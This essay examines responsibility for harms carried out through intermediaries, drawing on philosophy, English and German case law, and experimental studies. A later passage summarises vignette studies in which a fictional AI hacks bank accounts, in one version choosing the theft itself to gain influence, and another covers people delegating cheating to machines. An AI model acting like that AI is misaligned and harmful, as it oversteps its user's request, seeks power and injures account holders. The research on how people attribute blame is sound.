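The lie is the hardest case for anyone who requires authorization or joint action, because Omar has agreed to nothing and takes no direction from Stringer. Atenasio and Wiland could still blame Stringer for lying and for trying to get Mouzone killed. But if they stop there, they cannot blame him for the killing itself, even though he invented the only reason Omar had to commit it. Story avoids this problem if he treats a transmitted intention as just one way of becoming responsible for what someone else does.

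The order raises a different problem for the authorization view. In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez argues that nobody can authorize a crime, because we can only authorize others to do what we are entitled to do ourselves. He compares a mafia boss who "authorizes" a killing to a board game player who authorizes another to buy a country, an authorization that has no force outside the game. If he is right, Stringer cannot have authorized Roland in this sense, and Atenasio would need a weaker kind of authorization, perhaps just an agreement that Roland will act for Stringer.

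Bazargan-Forward and Blomberg disagree about whether such an agreement is enough when it plays no part in causing the act. Suppose Goon forgets his promise and later maims the rival, without realizing who she is, because she insulted him in the street. Bazargan-Forward thinks Contender is still accountable for the wrongful purpose of the attack. Blomberg thinks he isn't, because Contender's reasons don't explain what Goon did. He compares the case to that of a man who decides to go to the gym because exercise helps him sleep, and then forgets his decision. A week later, a poster of a muscular man makes him want a six-pack, so he goes to the gym. He has done what he decided to do, but not in order to sleep better.

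Another of Bazargan-Forward's cases is harder for a causal view. A villain collects money to hire a hitman, and hundreds of criminals send small donations that add up to far more than she needs. No single donation affects whether she can hire him, yet each donor seems to bear some responsibility. Blomberg admits he is less sure about this case, and suggests that the answer may lie in a more sophisticated account of causal involvement or in the donors' membership of a group that together pays for the killing. Intending and foreseeing a result that one's act causes may therefore be enough for responsibility but not necessary for it.

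This does not yet show that telling the truth is as bad as telling the lie. To make the two cases as similar as possible, Blomberg supposes that only Stringer and Mouzone know about the murder. Stringer can then predict the effect of telling Omar the truth as well as that of lying to him. The lie may make Omar less to blame, since he acts on false evidence. But this would make Stringer more to blame for the killing only if they shared a fixed amount of blame.

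A defender of the truthful Stringer has a better reply. Suppose a friend who wishes Mouzone no harm tells Omar the same thing, because she thinks Omar has a right to know how the man he loved died. Like Stringer, she thinks Omar will probably kill Mouzone. If she does nothing wrong, Stringer's words can be wrong only because of his intention, and some philosophers deny that a bad intention can make a permissible act wrong. They could say that Stringer did something permissible for a terrible reason.

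Blomberg holds that Stringer can be fully to blame for the killing even if telling the truth is not in itself culpable. This fits how we judge people who reveal a political activist's identity online in the hope that others will attack her. What they post may be true, and a journalist might have had good reason to publish it, but they are using it to harm her. Still, Testimony depends on Stringer's intention in a way that Lone Killer does not, because shooting a man who poses no threat is wrong whatever the gunman hopes to achieve.

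### Luck, and Omar's change of heart

Suppose ten people in Stringer's position each tell an Omar the truth, with the same intention and the same chance that he will kill. On average, eight of the victims will die. In the other two cases, Omar might see a police car and go home. Blomberg assumes that such luck can affect what people are to blame for, and how much. On that assumption, eight of the informants are to blame for a killing, and the other two only for trying to bring one about.

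Many philosophers reject this assumption. They think it unfair to blame people for what they do not directly control, so they would blame all ten equally for what each tried to do. On their view, nobody is responsible for anything beyond his own body or will, so Stringer is responsible for neither Omar's act in Testimony nor Mouzone's death in Lone Killer. Blomberg therefore addresses his argument to people who accept that luck can matter. Those who reject this must give up his conclusion, but that gives them no reason to blame Stringer less for talking to Omar than for shooting.

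Story uses the term "interpersonal moral luck" for cases in which one person's action affects another's moral status in a way the second person can't control. He argues that people exposed to such luck often have special claims against those who expose them to it. Suppose Stringer orders the killing in a rage and regrets it an hour later. He can then ask Roland to stop for his own sake as well as for Mouzone's, because Roland's next act may make Stringer responsible for a death.

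Acting through an intermediary also gives the first agent time to prevent the outcome. A gunman cannot stop a bullet he has fired, although he may be able to call an ambulance. Omar has to find Mouzone before he can kill him, and in the meantime Stringer could warn Mouzone. If Stringer has that chance and does not take it, he has both set the killing in motion and chosen not to prevent it.

### Means that Stringer did not foresee

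Suppose Stringer expects Omar to shoot Mouzone in the street. Omar instead sets fire to Mouzone's house at night, killing Mouzone and two neighbours. Stringer intended and foresaw Mouzone's death, but he did not foresee the fire.

Stringer's responsibility for Mouzone's death under the principle depends on whether it came about in "roughly" the way he intended. Blomberg doesn't say how close the match has to be. If Stringer's plan was simply that Omar would take revenge, the fire is one way of carrying it out. Saying that he had expected a gun would be a poor excuse, since he left the choice of weapon to Omar. In general, the more an agent leaves to the intermediary, the more ways the result can come about as he intended.

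If Omar kills Mouzone in an especially brutal way that Stringer had no reason to expect, the brutality does not show Stringer's ill will or add to his blame. If Stringer wants Mouzone to suffer but Omar kills him painlessly in his sleep, Blomberg thinks the cruelty Stringer hoped for does not add to his blame for the killing.

The neighbours' deaths fall outside the principle, because Stringer neither intended nor foresaw them. He may still be responsible for them if he knowingly took an unjustified risk (recklessness) or failed to notice a risk he should have noticed (negligence). Blomberg finds it plausible that someone can recklessly or negligently bring about another person's free wrongdoing and be to blame for it, though not fully.

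Much then depends on what Stringer knew about Omar. If he knew that Omar had burned down houses before, he was reckless. If he would have learned this by asking a few questions, he was probably negligent. If Omar had always taken care to spare bystanders, the neighbours' deaths may be Omar's fault alone. But if Stringer had been certain that neighbours would die and did not care, he could not excuse himself by saying he never intended their deaths. Sartorio's original principle requires only that the agent foresee the outcome, so it would make him responsible for them.

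Blomberg takes an example of negligence from the philosopher Holly Smith. A doctor fails to tell a colleague about a recent finding that the usual treatment for premature infants has a harmful side effect. The colleague uses the treatment and an infant suffers harm. Smith holds the doctor to blame for the harm, and Blomberg thinks the doctor is equally to blame for the colleague's use of the treatment. The colleague chose the treatment, and the doctor wanted nobody to come to harm.

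According to Garcia-Godinez's *Proxy Responsibility*, a spokesperson who ignores her company's instructions has to make good any damage her announcement does, though the company may also be liable if it failed to supervise her. The company is then at fault for leaving her unsupervised, but the announcement does not become its own act. On Blomberg's view, by contrast, a careless person can be to blame for what the intermediary did as well as for being careless.

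On both views, it matters what the first agent could have expected, and he can expect a kind of harm without knowing the details. Someone who posts an activist's address so that strangers will harass her doesn't know who will turn up, or whether they will shout, break windows or start a fire. But he knows that he is inviting angry people to choose their own methods and that some may choose violence, which is enough to make him reckless.

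## When does criminal law treat the intermediary's choice as breaking the chain?

Blomberg concludes that Stringer is morally fully to blame for the killing. English and American courts would reason differently because they apply the autonomy doctrine, under which a later person's free, informed and deliberate act breaks the chain between the first person's act and the result. Only the later person then counts as having caused the result.

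The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, restated the doctrine in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* in 2007. The legal blog post *Causing trouble* (2007) reproduces the passage, in which the court described "informed adults of sound mind" as able to decide for themselves how to act. Under the court's rule, if someone makes a voluntary and informed decision to do something, nobody else has caused them to do it. The court listed exceptions for people who are young, vulnerable or not fully responsible for their actions, and for cases of duress, necessity, deception and mistake.

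The court relied on a 1989 article by Glanville Williams, an English criminal lawyer. Williams wrote that urging someone to do something, or telling them that they will benefit from it, may make them much more likely to do it, but does not make them act in the way that a hot stove makes a kettle boil. He added that the person's act starts a new chain "within the doctrine of responsibility", which suggests that he was describing how lawyers assign responsibility rather than how events cause one another.

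The American scholar Sanford Kadish set out a similar rule in 1985. *Accomplice Liability* (Capps, 2020) describes it as a rule about crimes that consist in bringing about a result, such as murder. A person does not commit such a crime if someone else's voluntary action lies on the causal chain between her act and the result.

Both versions depend on what the law counts as a voluntary action. The intermediary's action is voluntary, and so breaks the chain, when he is old enough, of sound mind, informed about what he is doing, and free from serious pressure.

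### The man who injected himself

Kennedy lived in the same hostel as Marco Bosque. In September 1996 Bosque told Kennedy he wanted something to make him sleep. Kennedy warned him not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a dose of heroin and handed him the syringe. Bosque injected himself, gave the syringe back and soon afterwards stopped breathing. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter.

Kennedy's manslaughter conviction required an unlawful act by him that caused Bosque's death. Supplying heroin was unlawful, but it did not count as the cause because Bosque had decided to take the drug. The prosecution therefore argued that Kennedy had administered the heroin, which would have been a crime under an Act of 1861. The House of Lords rejected this too, because Bosque had a choice whether to inject himself and knew what he was doing: "It was his act." The court held that a supplier is never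 guilty of manslaughter in such circumstances when the person who takes the drug is a fully informed and responsible adult.

The court also overruled an earlier decision against a man who had held a belt tight around a drug user's arm during the injection. He resembles the assistant who holds the wires while a patient moves his own arm. He gave physical help, but the user controlled the needle.

Bosque had been drinking, and he died acutely intoxicated by opiates and alcohol. His drinking might raise doubts about how freely he chose to take heroin, but the prosecution did not rely on any of the exceptions. *Kennedy* is therefore clearer authority on the effect of a free and informed choice than on what counts as one.

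### Intermediaries who leave the chain intact

The standard example of an intermediary too young to break the chain comes from 1840. Catherine Michael, who wanted her baby dead, gave his nurse a bottle of laudanum, a preparation of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld Michael's conviction for murder, treating her as if she had given the poison herself.

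Criminal lawyers call such a child an innocent agent, meaning an intermediary who acts but is not criminally responsible. The nurse would also have been one if she had given the laudanum, because Michael had deceived her about what was in the bottle. The case is strange because the nurse freely decided not to use the bottle, which ended Michael's plan, and a child whom Michael had never thought of using then caused the death. The court still attributed the death to Michael.

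A 2021 case concerned soundness of mind. The Court of Appeal upheld the manslaughter conviction of a man who had sold DNP, a poisonous industrial chemical, as a slimming aid. A customer with bulimia took it and died. Like Bosque, she had taken the drug herself. The court held that her choice would be the legal cause of her death only if it was, or might have been, fully free, voluntary and informed, so the prosecution had to make the jury sure that it was not.

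Pressure can keep the chain of causation intact even when the intermediary is a competent adult. In *R v Pagett* (Court of Appeal, 1983), David Pagett abducted Gail Kinchen, a pregnant girl of 16, and held her in his Birmingham flat. When armed police arrived, he pushed her in front of him up a dark staircase and fired at two officers. They fired back, and three of their bullets hit her. She died, and a jury convicted Pagett of manslaughter.

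Pagett's barrister argued that nobody is guilty of homicide unless he, or someone acting with him, fired the fatal shot. The court refused to adopt that rule. It explained, in an extract on the case-law page *Pagett, Regina v*, that an intervening act breaks the chain only when it is "so independent of the act of the accused" that it alone should count as the cause. The officers' shots were not independent in this way, because the officers were doing their duty and defending themselves against a man who was shooting at them.

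The officers in *Pagett*, however, acted in ignorance as well as under pressure. They fired intentionally, but they could see practically nothing on the stairs and did not know that Pagett was using Gail as a shield, so they did not shoot her intentionally. Their ignorance would have made it hard to treat her death as their free choice even if they had been under no threat. A cleaner test of the effect of pressure would involve an officer who sees the hostage and fires anyway because he will otherwise die.

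Berlinah Wallace's case was harder because the victim had time to think. According to Guildhall Chambers' *Richard Smith QC secures the acquittal of Berlinah Wallace* (2018), she threw sulphuric acid over her partner, Mark van Dongen, in September 2015 and caused catastrophic injuries. Doctors ended his life by euthanasia in January 2017. The trial judge ruled that Wallace had not legally caused his death. The Court of Appeal restored the murder charge in *Wallace, R v* (2018), but the jury at the new trial acquitted her of murder.

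Van Dongen made his decision because of the suffering Wallace had inflicted on him. But he knew exactly what he was choosing and had more than a year to consider it, whereas the officers on the staircase had seconds. His choice was free if freedom requires only clear deliberation, but not if it requires the absence of terrible alternatives. The legal scholars A. P. Simester and G. R. Sullivan criticized the decision to restore the charge, and critics have argued that it departed from *Kennedy*.

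### What the intermediary has to know

The courts have recently had to decide what an "informed" choice is. Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher of 69, believed that Benjamin Field loved him and had changed his will in Field's favour. Farquhar died in October 2015, probably from a combination of whisky and his prescribed sedative, Dalmane. The Court of Appeal's *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026) quotes a journal entry in which Field listed drinks and wrote an instruction to "feed" Dalmane. The prosecution presented the entry as a plan for murder.

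Farquhar drank the whisky voluntarily and knew what it was. The trial judge nevertheless told the jury they could find that Field caused Farquhar's death by giving him the drink, unless Farquhar knew that Field meant it to kill him. The jury convicted Field of murder in 2019.

Field lost his first appeal in 2021. The judges compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a friend has promised to rescue him, when the friend secretly intends to let him drown. The friend's intention makes the swim more dangerous than the swimmer thinks. The judges reasoned that Farquhar likewise believed he was drinking with someone who would look after him.

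Five years later, a differently constituted Court of Appeal (2026) quashed the conviction. It held that Field's secret intention did not change the act of drinking whisky or make Farquhar's decision uninformed. With respect to the whisky, Field was in much the same position as Kennedy. The court also criticized the judge for letting the jury convict on any of three alleged methods of killing without properly settling what had happened.

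The prosecution appealed, and the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the appeal in December 2026. Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case* reports that the court held that *Kennedy* was still good law, and that a decision to drink or take a drug is not uninformed merely because the supplier secretly intends it to be fatal.

The comparison with the swimmer is partly persuasive, because a man who drinks heavily beside a loving partner may well count on him to call an ambulance. But the judge did not ask the jury whether Farquhar had relied on Field for such help, or whether the drinking was therefore more dangerous than he realized, and instead treated Farquhar's ignorance of Field's intention as enough. The ruling would also not protect someone who slipped the sedative into the whisky, because the victim would not know what he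 was swallowing and so would be ignorant about the act itself.

In Testimony, Omar does not know that Stringer wants Mouzone dead, but by the reasoning in Field's case his decision is still informed, because he knows what he is doing and to whom. If Stringer instead handed Omar a loaded gun, told him it contained blanks, and persuaded him to fire it at Mouzone as a joke, Omar would be an innocent agent and Stringer would be the murderer.

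In Deception, Stringer's lie is about Omar's reason for killing. Omar is wrong about what Mouzone did, but he knows he is killing a man, and revenge would be no defence even if he were right. He is guilty of murder, so he cannot be an innocent agent in the ordinary sense. In law, a lie about the gun matters more than a lie about the motive, although both may be equally effective at getting Mouzone killed.

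### Why the doctrine creates a need for accomplices

If only Omar caused the death, the law needs another basis for convicting people who get others to kill. Capps explains that basis with a simpler crime, theft. Alice pays Peter to take Violet's wallet and put it in Alice's purse while Alice distracts Violet. Under Kadish's rule, Alice did not commit the theft herself, because Peter acted voluntarily. But she helped and encouraged him, so she is guilty of theft as his accomplice. If Peter had programmed a drone to take the wallet, he would have committed the theft himself, because a drone does not act voluntarily.

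Williams thought this was why the law had to develop the notion of an accomplice. "Principals cause, accomplices encourage (or otherwise influence) or help", he wrote. If the instigator counted as causing the crime, he would be a principal too, and there would be no separate role for accomplices.

An accomplice's guilt derives from the principal's, so the principal must have committed a crime. If Peter is five years old, he commits no theft, and Alice is guilty as a principal acting through an innocent agent. But Kennedy was not liable for Bosque's death as either a principal or an accomplice. He did not cause it, because Bosque freely chose to inject himself, and he could not be Bosque's accomplice, because Bosque committed no crime by doing so. *Causing trouble* points out that the result might differ in countries where using heroin is an offence. Parliament has closed a similar gap for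 suicide, which is not a crime in England, by making it a separate offence to encourage or assist one.

Jurisdictions also disagree about what mental state makes someone an accomplice. Capps reports that Missouri requires the purpose of promoting the crime, while Washington State requires only knowledge that one's action will promote or facilitate it. Scholars disagree about whether an accomplice must contribute causally to the crime. Christopher Kutz thinks an accomplice need not, whereas Joshua Dressler thinks serious offences should require a major causal contribution.

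The autonomy doctrine shows only that Stringer is not the principal. Blomberg's claim that he would escape liability in Testimony therefore also requires that he not be an accomplice. He did not ask Omar to kill Mouzone or tell him where to find him, which favours Blomberg's reading. But English law also covers people who "procure" a crime, which the Court of Appeal defined in 1975 as producing something by endeavour. The court was considering a person who secretly laces a driver's drinks, so the driver's choice was not informed. A prosecutor could still try to argue that Stringer procured a murder, because he set out to produce one and succeeded.

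### The perpetrator behind the perpetrator

German criminal law also distinguishes perpetrators from instigators and helpers, but it does not always treat a responsible intermediary's choice as breaking the chain. The German Criminal Code provides that someone can commit an offence "through another". Usually, as in *Michael*, the intermediary is not fully liable, because he is a child, is mistaken or acts under duress. But German courts have also accepted a "perpetrator behind the perpetrator", who commits a crime through someone who is himself fully liable for it.

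In a case the Federal Court of Justice decided in 1988, two people persuaded a gullible policeman that an evil being called the Cat King would destroy millions of people unless he sacrificed a certain woman. He stabbed her, but she survived. He thought he was allowed to kill one person to save so many, but the court held that he could have avoided this mistake and was therefore guilty of attempted murder. It held that the two who deceived him were also guilty of attempted murder as perpetrators, because they had created his delusion and used it to control his actions.

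The doctrine can apply even when the intermediary makes no mistake. In 1963 the legal scholar Claus Roxin argued that the leaders of an organization can control a crime through replaceable subordinates, because if one refuses, another will carry out the order. The Federal Court of Justice used a version of this idea in 1994 to convict members of East Germany's National Defence Council for the killing of people who tried to cross the border. Both the leaders and the guards who fired were guilty as perpetrators.

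Roxin's argument resembles the argument from robust causation. Suppose two guards can see the fugitive, and each has an independent 0.2 chance of refusing to shoot. The chance that both refuse is 0.04. Each guard chooses freely, but the leaders can rely on at least one of them shooting more than they can rely on either guard alone. Stringer has no such control in Testimony, because nobody will replace Omar if he goes home.

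The German approach changes the description of the crime more than the punishment. An instigator in Germany faces the same range of sentences as a perpetrator, so a court could punish a leader severely without the doctrine. But calling him an instigator implies that the guards committed the killings and that he prompted them. Under the 1994 decision, the killings are his own crimes too, which seems more accurate for a man who ran the system that produced them.

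### A moral truth or a useful rule?

Defenders of the autonomy doctrine can argue that it respects people's ability to decide for themselves. Kadish offered an argument of this kind, though he withheld judgment on its merits. On this argument, we see people as controlling their choices in a way that water does not control whether it boils, so we hold them responsible for what they choose and do not treat their choices as caused by others. The philosopher R. A. Duff has also defended the distinction between committing a crime and being an accomplice to it.

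Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, thinks the separate category of accomplice liability is superfluous because, if people who help and encourage crimes contribute to causing them, they can be liable on that basis, and the law need not derive their guilt from someone else's. Antje du Bois-Pedain also criticizes the doctrine. Capps goes further than Moore and argues that the common law, properly understood, recognizes only one way to be guilty of a crime, which is to commit it. He observes that when Elizabeth Anscombe accused President Truman of committing massacres at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, her critics disputed the word "massacre", but nobody seriously replied that the pilots had committed them instead.

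Blomberg rejects a moral version of the doctrine but allows for it as a legal policy, which can explain why courts sometimes set it aside. In 1998 the House of Lords held that a company had caused diesel to pollute a river, although an unknown person, possibly acting freely and deliberately, had opened the tap on its tank. In *Kennedy* the court limited this ruling to its context and said that causation is not "a single, unvarying concept". A vandal is equally free in a homicide case and a pollution case, so if the vandal's choice breaks the chain only in the homicide case, the difference must come from the purposes of the two laws.

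One purpose of the doctrine could be to avoid trials that depend entirely on a hidden intention. Stringer and a well-meaning friend might tell Omar the truth in the same words. If Stringer could be guilty of murder for saying them, the friend would have reason to fear prosecution too, because a jury might decide that she had secretly hoped for the killing. People might then keep quiet about things that others have a right to know. The doctrine protects speakers by making their intentions irrelevant once the listener has made an informed choice.

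But courts regularly determine what people intended, including in cases against accomplices. In Field's case, the jury was sure that he had intended to kill, and the evidence included his journal. Once a jury has settled what someone like Field intended, problems of proof can justify letting him go free only if they support a general rule whose benefits in other cases outweigh the harm of letting him go free. That is a reasonable defence of a legal rule, but it doesn't support the claim that Field was not morally responsible for what he intended and brought about.

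### Choosing without being answerable

The cases show that whether the intermediary is guilty of a crime does not settle whether the chain breaks.

| Intermediary | Made a choice? | Guilty of a crime? | Chain broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosque, injecting himself | Yes | No | Yes |
| Omar, told the truth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The child who gave the laudanum | Yes | No | No |
| The officers who shot Gail Kinchen | Yes | No | No |
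| The East German border guards | Yes | Yes | No, under German law |

Neither Bosque nor the child is criminally liable. Bosque was a responsible adult, but what he did was not a crime. The child could not be held responsible for the choice. The officers were responsible adults too, but Pagett's attack justified their decision to shoot, so nobody could fairly blame them for Gail's death.

The child's case matters most for the wider question because the child decided a great deal. Nobody told the child to pick up the bottle, or when to give the laudanum, or how much. Michael could not have predicted any of this, and in most other circumstances the bottle would have stayed on the mantelpiece. She would have had a good defence if the law required robust causation or a close match between plan and result. But the child's lack of responsibility was enough to keep the chain of causation intact.

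An unbroken chain of causation does not by itself make the original agent guilty. If a visitor had left her own sleeping pills on the same mantelpiece and the child had given those to the baby, the child's choice would not have broken the chain from her act, just as it did not break the chain from Michael's. But the visitor would not be guilty of murder, because she did not intend any harm. Whether she was guilty of any other offence would depend on how careless she had been.

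## Do people blame the instructor less when the intermediary decides?

Legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so it matters how ordinary people judge someone who gives an instruction and lets an intermediary decide how to carry it out. Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested this in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, using five online studies with participants from the United Kingdom and the United States. The experiments on robust causation did not examine this question.

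In most of the studies, participants read that an AI system had hacked hundreds of accounts at a bank after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. The bank and its clients lost millions of dollars. Participants rated Henry and the AI from 0 to 100 on how much each had caused the losses, how much each was to blame, and how well each could have foreseen them. They were willing to rate the AI on all three measures, whether or not such a system really is a second agent.

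In the opening study, Henry asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided by itself that hacking accounts was the best way to do it. The 50 participants rated the AI much higher than Henry for causing the losses (80.4 against 42.2) and for blame (78.4 against 45).

In the next study, about 160 participants each read one of three versions of the story. Henry wanted money for a political campaign in all of them. In one version, he chose both the goal and the means by ordering the AI to get the money by infiltrating accounts at the bank. In another, he asked only for quick money, and the AI chose the means. In the third, he told the AI about his political plans without asking for anything. The AI concluded that money would increase its own influence and hacked the accounts to get it.

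| What Henry did | Causality | Blame | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | Henry 82.4, AI 61.8 | Henry 87.2, AI 47.1 | Henry 81.5, AI 51.5 |
| Asked only for money | Henry 50.9, AI 79.5 | Henry 49.7, AI 73.8 | Henry 42.4, AI 68.9 |
| Asked for nothing | Henry 48.1, AI 78.2 | Henry 49.4, AI 73.2 | Henry 41.3, AI 69.4 |

When the AI chose the means, Henry's causal rating fell by more than 30 points and the AI's overtook it. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference to any of these ratings. Oddly, Henry still scored 48 for causing a theft when he had only talked about his plans.

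### Autonomy or innocent intent?

Carro and Lagnado suggest that the AI's autonomy explains much of this pattern. An AI that follows an order to hack a bank looks like a tool under Henry's control, whereas one that comes up with the idea itself looks like the source of the crime. But Henry's apparent intent also differs between these versions. They describe the Henry who orders the hacking as "a malicious user", but when he asks only for money, they tell participants that he didn't specifically ask the AI to commit any crime. His ratings might therefore have fallen because he meant no harm, regardless of how much the AI decided.

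Earlier research gives reason to expect this. In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) found that when people rated events in sequences that ended badly, they rated intentional and foreseeable actions as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional actions or physical events. Cushman (2008) found that people judge whether an act is wrong mainly by the agent's mental state, but judge blame by both the mental state and the causal link to the harm. A change in Henry's intent could therefore lower both how causal people rate him and how much they blame him.

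The version in which Henry asks for nothing also favours the intent explanation. The AI has more freedom there than when he asks for money, but Henry is just as innocent, and his ratings hardly change. They fall sharply only when his intent changes along with the AI's freedom. The autonomy explanation could still hold if choosing the means is all the freedom that matters. The AI's own causal rating may also support it, since that rating rose from 62 to 79.5 when the AI chose the means. Henry's innocence does not directly explain the rise, because participants did not have to divide a fixed total between him and the AI.

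In the opening study, about 26 per cent of participants' written explanations referred to intent or foreseeability, 20 per cent to autonomy and 18 per cent to a broken norm, so the explanations do not settle the matter.

To separate the two explanations, we would need a version in which Henry wants the theft and the AI freely chooses how to commit it. He might write, "Take money from this bank's customers, and do it however you like." The rest of the story would stay the same, and the word "malicious" would appear either in every version or in none. The table shows Henry's causal ratings for the combinations the study included.

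| | Henry names the means | The AI picks the means |
|---|---|---|
| Henry wants a theft | 82 | No data |
| Henry wants no crime | No data | 51 |

If the guilty Henry who leaves the means open still scored about 82, innocence would explain the drop to 51. If he also scored about 51, the AI's freedom would explain it. A score in between would suggest that both matter. In the other empty cell, Henry might tell the AI to collect donations through a particular payment page, not knowing that the page drains donors' accounts. The AI would have nothing to decide, so a low rating for Henry could only come from his innocence.

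The guilty Henry who leaves the means open matters most for the wider dispute, because he resembles Stringer, who wanted Mouzone dead and left the rest to Omar. The Henry who ordered the hacking is already a little like this. He named the bank and told the AI to infiltrate its accounts, but the AI found the security flaws, got past the protections and moved the money. People still rated him 82. This suggests that leaving the details to an intermediary does little to lower people's ratings of someone who wanted the crime, but testing whether it lowers them at all would require a version in which Henry dictated every step.

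### Human instigators and executors

Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, studied chains with a human intermediary. In one study, they varied each person's intent separately. In their story, Adam gives Ben specific instructions for attacking Veronica and tells him to make it look like an accident. Ben attacks her and she dies of her injuries.

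In the first study, when 90 British participants could score each man freely, they rated Ben higher than Adam for causing her death (89.9 against 75.0), blame (91.0 against 83.4) and deserved punishment (87.7 against 79.9). The two causal ratings add up to about 165, so participants, like Blomberg, did not treat responsibility as a fixed total to be divided between the two men.

Ben may have scored higher simply because he was closer to the death in the chain of events. In a version written to test this, Veronica survives with a permanently damaged leg and later dies when the injury makes her fall down a flight of stairs. Both men's causal ratings were somewhat lower in this version and no longer differed significantly. Yet both still averaged above 75, so the added event did not come close to clearing either man.

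In the third study, 136 participants considered a scenario in which Adam told Ben either to kill Veronica or only to "rough her up", and Ben killed her either intentionally or by accident. When Adam told Ben to kill her, Adam's causal rating (88.9) did not differ significantly from Ben's (91.8), and their blame ratings were almost identical. When Adam ordered only a beating, he scored 80.3 and Ben scored 95.4.

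Ben's intent made no significant difference to how participants rated the two men relative to each other. This is surprising for the version in which Adam orders a beating and Ben decides to kill, because we would most expect Ben's choice to separate Adam from the death when Ben goes beyond his instructions for a purpose of his own. Participants did rate Adam lower in that version, but they did so because he had not meant Veronica to die, and they also rated him lower when Ben killed her by accident.

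These results make it more plausible that intent explains Henry's ratings, but they do not replace the missing version of his story. Cheung and colleagues varied what Ben wanted, not how much Adam left him to decide. Adam is also never innocent, because he always orders a violent attack. This may be why his causal rating stayed at 80 while Henry's fell to 51. Many of the ratings were so near the top of the scale that a small effect of Ben's intent would have been hard to detect.

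### Swapping the human and the AI

Ben scored higher than Adam for carrying out an attack, but the AI scored lower than Henry for carrying out the hacking. Carro and Lagnado explain the difference by saying that Ben could have refused or changed the plan, whereas people may think of an AI as bound by its instructions.

A study with 160 participants swapped the roles, so that a rogue AI told Henry to get money by infiltrating the bank's accounts and he did it himself. Participants rated Henry 84.4 for causing the losses and the AI 56.3. The ratings were similar when Henry gave the order, at 82 for him and 62 for the AI. So when both wanted the theft, participants rated the human higher in either role.

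In another swapped version, the AI told Henry only to "generate money quickly", and hacking the bank was his idea. Henry scored 92.7 and the AI 27.4. The AI's score was much lower than the 50.9 Henry received when he gave the AI the same vague instruction.

One explanation is that people see a human as free in either role, so a human's decision reduces the instructor's responsibility more than an AI's does. This fits Hart and Honoré's view of free acts as barriers. But people may instead be reluctant to hold a machine responsible when there is a guilty human to blame. Swapping the roles cannot separate these explanations because every version has one human and one AI. A bank story with humans in both roles would help. In the murder story, Adam scored at least 75 for instigating an attack that another human carried out, while the AI scored only 56 for instigating a theft. If only the human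 executor's freedom mattered, Adam should have scored about as low as the AI. This is only a hint, because the two stories differ in other ways.

### Adding a developer, or dividing the AI

In the remaining two studies, each with about 160 participants, Carro and Lagnado added more parties to the story. One study added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Henry ordered the hacking, the developer had found in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. Henry scored 85.7 for causing the losses, the developer 77.9 and the AI 54.3. In the version where Henry asked only for money, the developer had failed to test the system properly. The developer then scored 81.8, the AI 73.3 and Henry 38.1.

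The researchers conclude that the developer's presence lowered Henry's causal rating, from 50.9 in the earlier study to 38.1, without affecting the AI's. The comparison is not quite fair, because the earlier story included Henry's explanation about a political campaign and the new one left it out. In the opening study, which also had no campaign, Henry scored 42.2. That is only about four points above his new rating, a difference that could easily be chance with samples of this size. The new story also gave participants another reason to blame Henry, because he went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. It is therefore hard to tell how much the developer's presence affected his rating.

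The last study divided the AI into a language model, which turned Henry's words into steps, and a tool, which took customers' login details and transferred the money. When Henry asked only for money, the language model scored 68.7 for causing the losses, the tool 78.4 and Henry 25.0. The paper compares Henry's score with the 50.9 he received when the AI was a single system. The opening study's 42.2 is again the closer comparison, but the fall is still large. His rating for blame also fell, from 45 in the opening study to 28.2.

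Dividing the AI into two components also lowered the AI's own causal rating, from 79.5 to an average of about 73.5. The paper reports this average as 68.7, which is the planning model's score alone.

Dividing the AI did not lower Henry's ratings when he had ordered the hacking. Participants rated him 88.7 for causing the losses and 92.9 for blame, slightly higher than when the AI was undivided. Dividing the AI thus seems to protect only a user who meant no harm. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility across the components and so left less for Henry. If so, participants treated responsibility as a fixed total, at least when Henry was innocent, although nobody had told them to.

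### Getting a machine to cheat

People may also use an intermediary to do something they would not do themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. Some of the 597 people in the first study reported the rolls themselves. Others had to let a machine report for them, which they could instruct by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing a set of example data to train it, or setting a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

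About 95 per cent of people who reported for themselves were honest. The figure was about 75 per cent for people who wrote rules, about 50 per cent for those who chose training data and about 15 per cent for those who set a goal. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine, and about half of those offered it used it. Their honesty rates were very similar.

The drop from 95 to 75 per cent surprised the researchers. Someone who writes a rule has to state the lie explicitly, for example by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die shows a one. Although the machine decides nothing, people were more willing to cheat through it than in person.

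The 15 per cent figure includes only people who set the dial to full accuracy, so someone who turned it one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. A person choosing at random among the dial's seven positions would have looked honest about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for a person choosing at random among three sets of training data. The number of options may therefore explain some of the difference between the methods, although Köbis and colleagues obtained the same main results when they measured how much people over-reported.

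A follow-up from the same research centre in Berlin, *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, shows more clearly how people used the dial. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues gave it to 788 people. With the original labels, 11 per cent chose full accuracy and 31 per cent chose maximum profit, so people were not choosing at random. No independent team seems to have published a replication by December 2026.

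One explanation of the original result is that a vague goal gives people deniability. *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with two of the researchers, compares explaining exactly how to lie on a tax form with asking someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking away. But people might find the vague request easier because they don't know what will happen, or because they don't have to ask for the lie explicitly.

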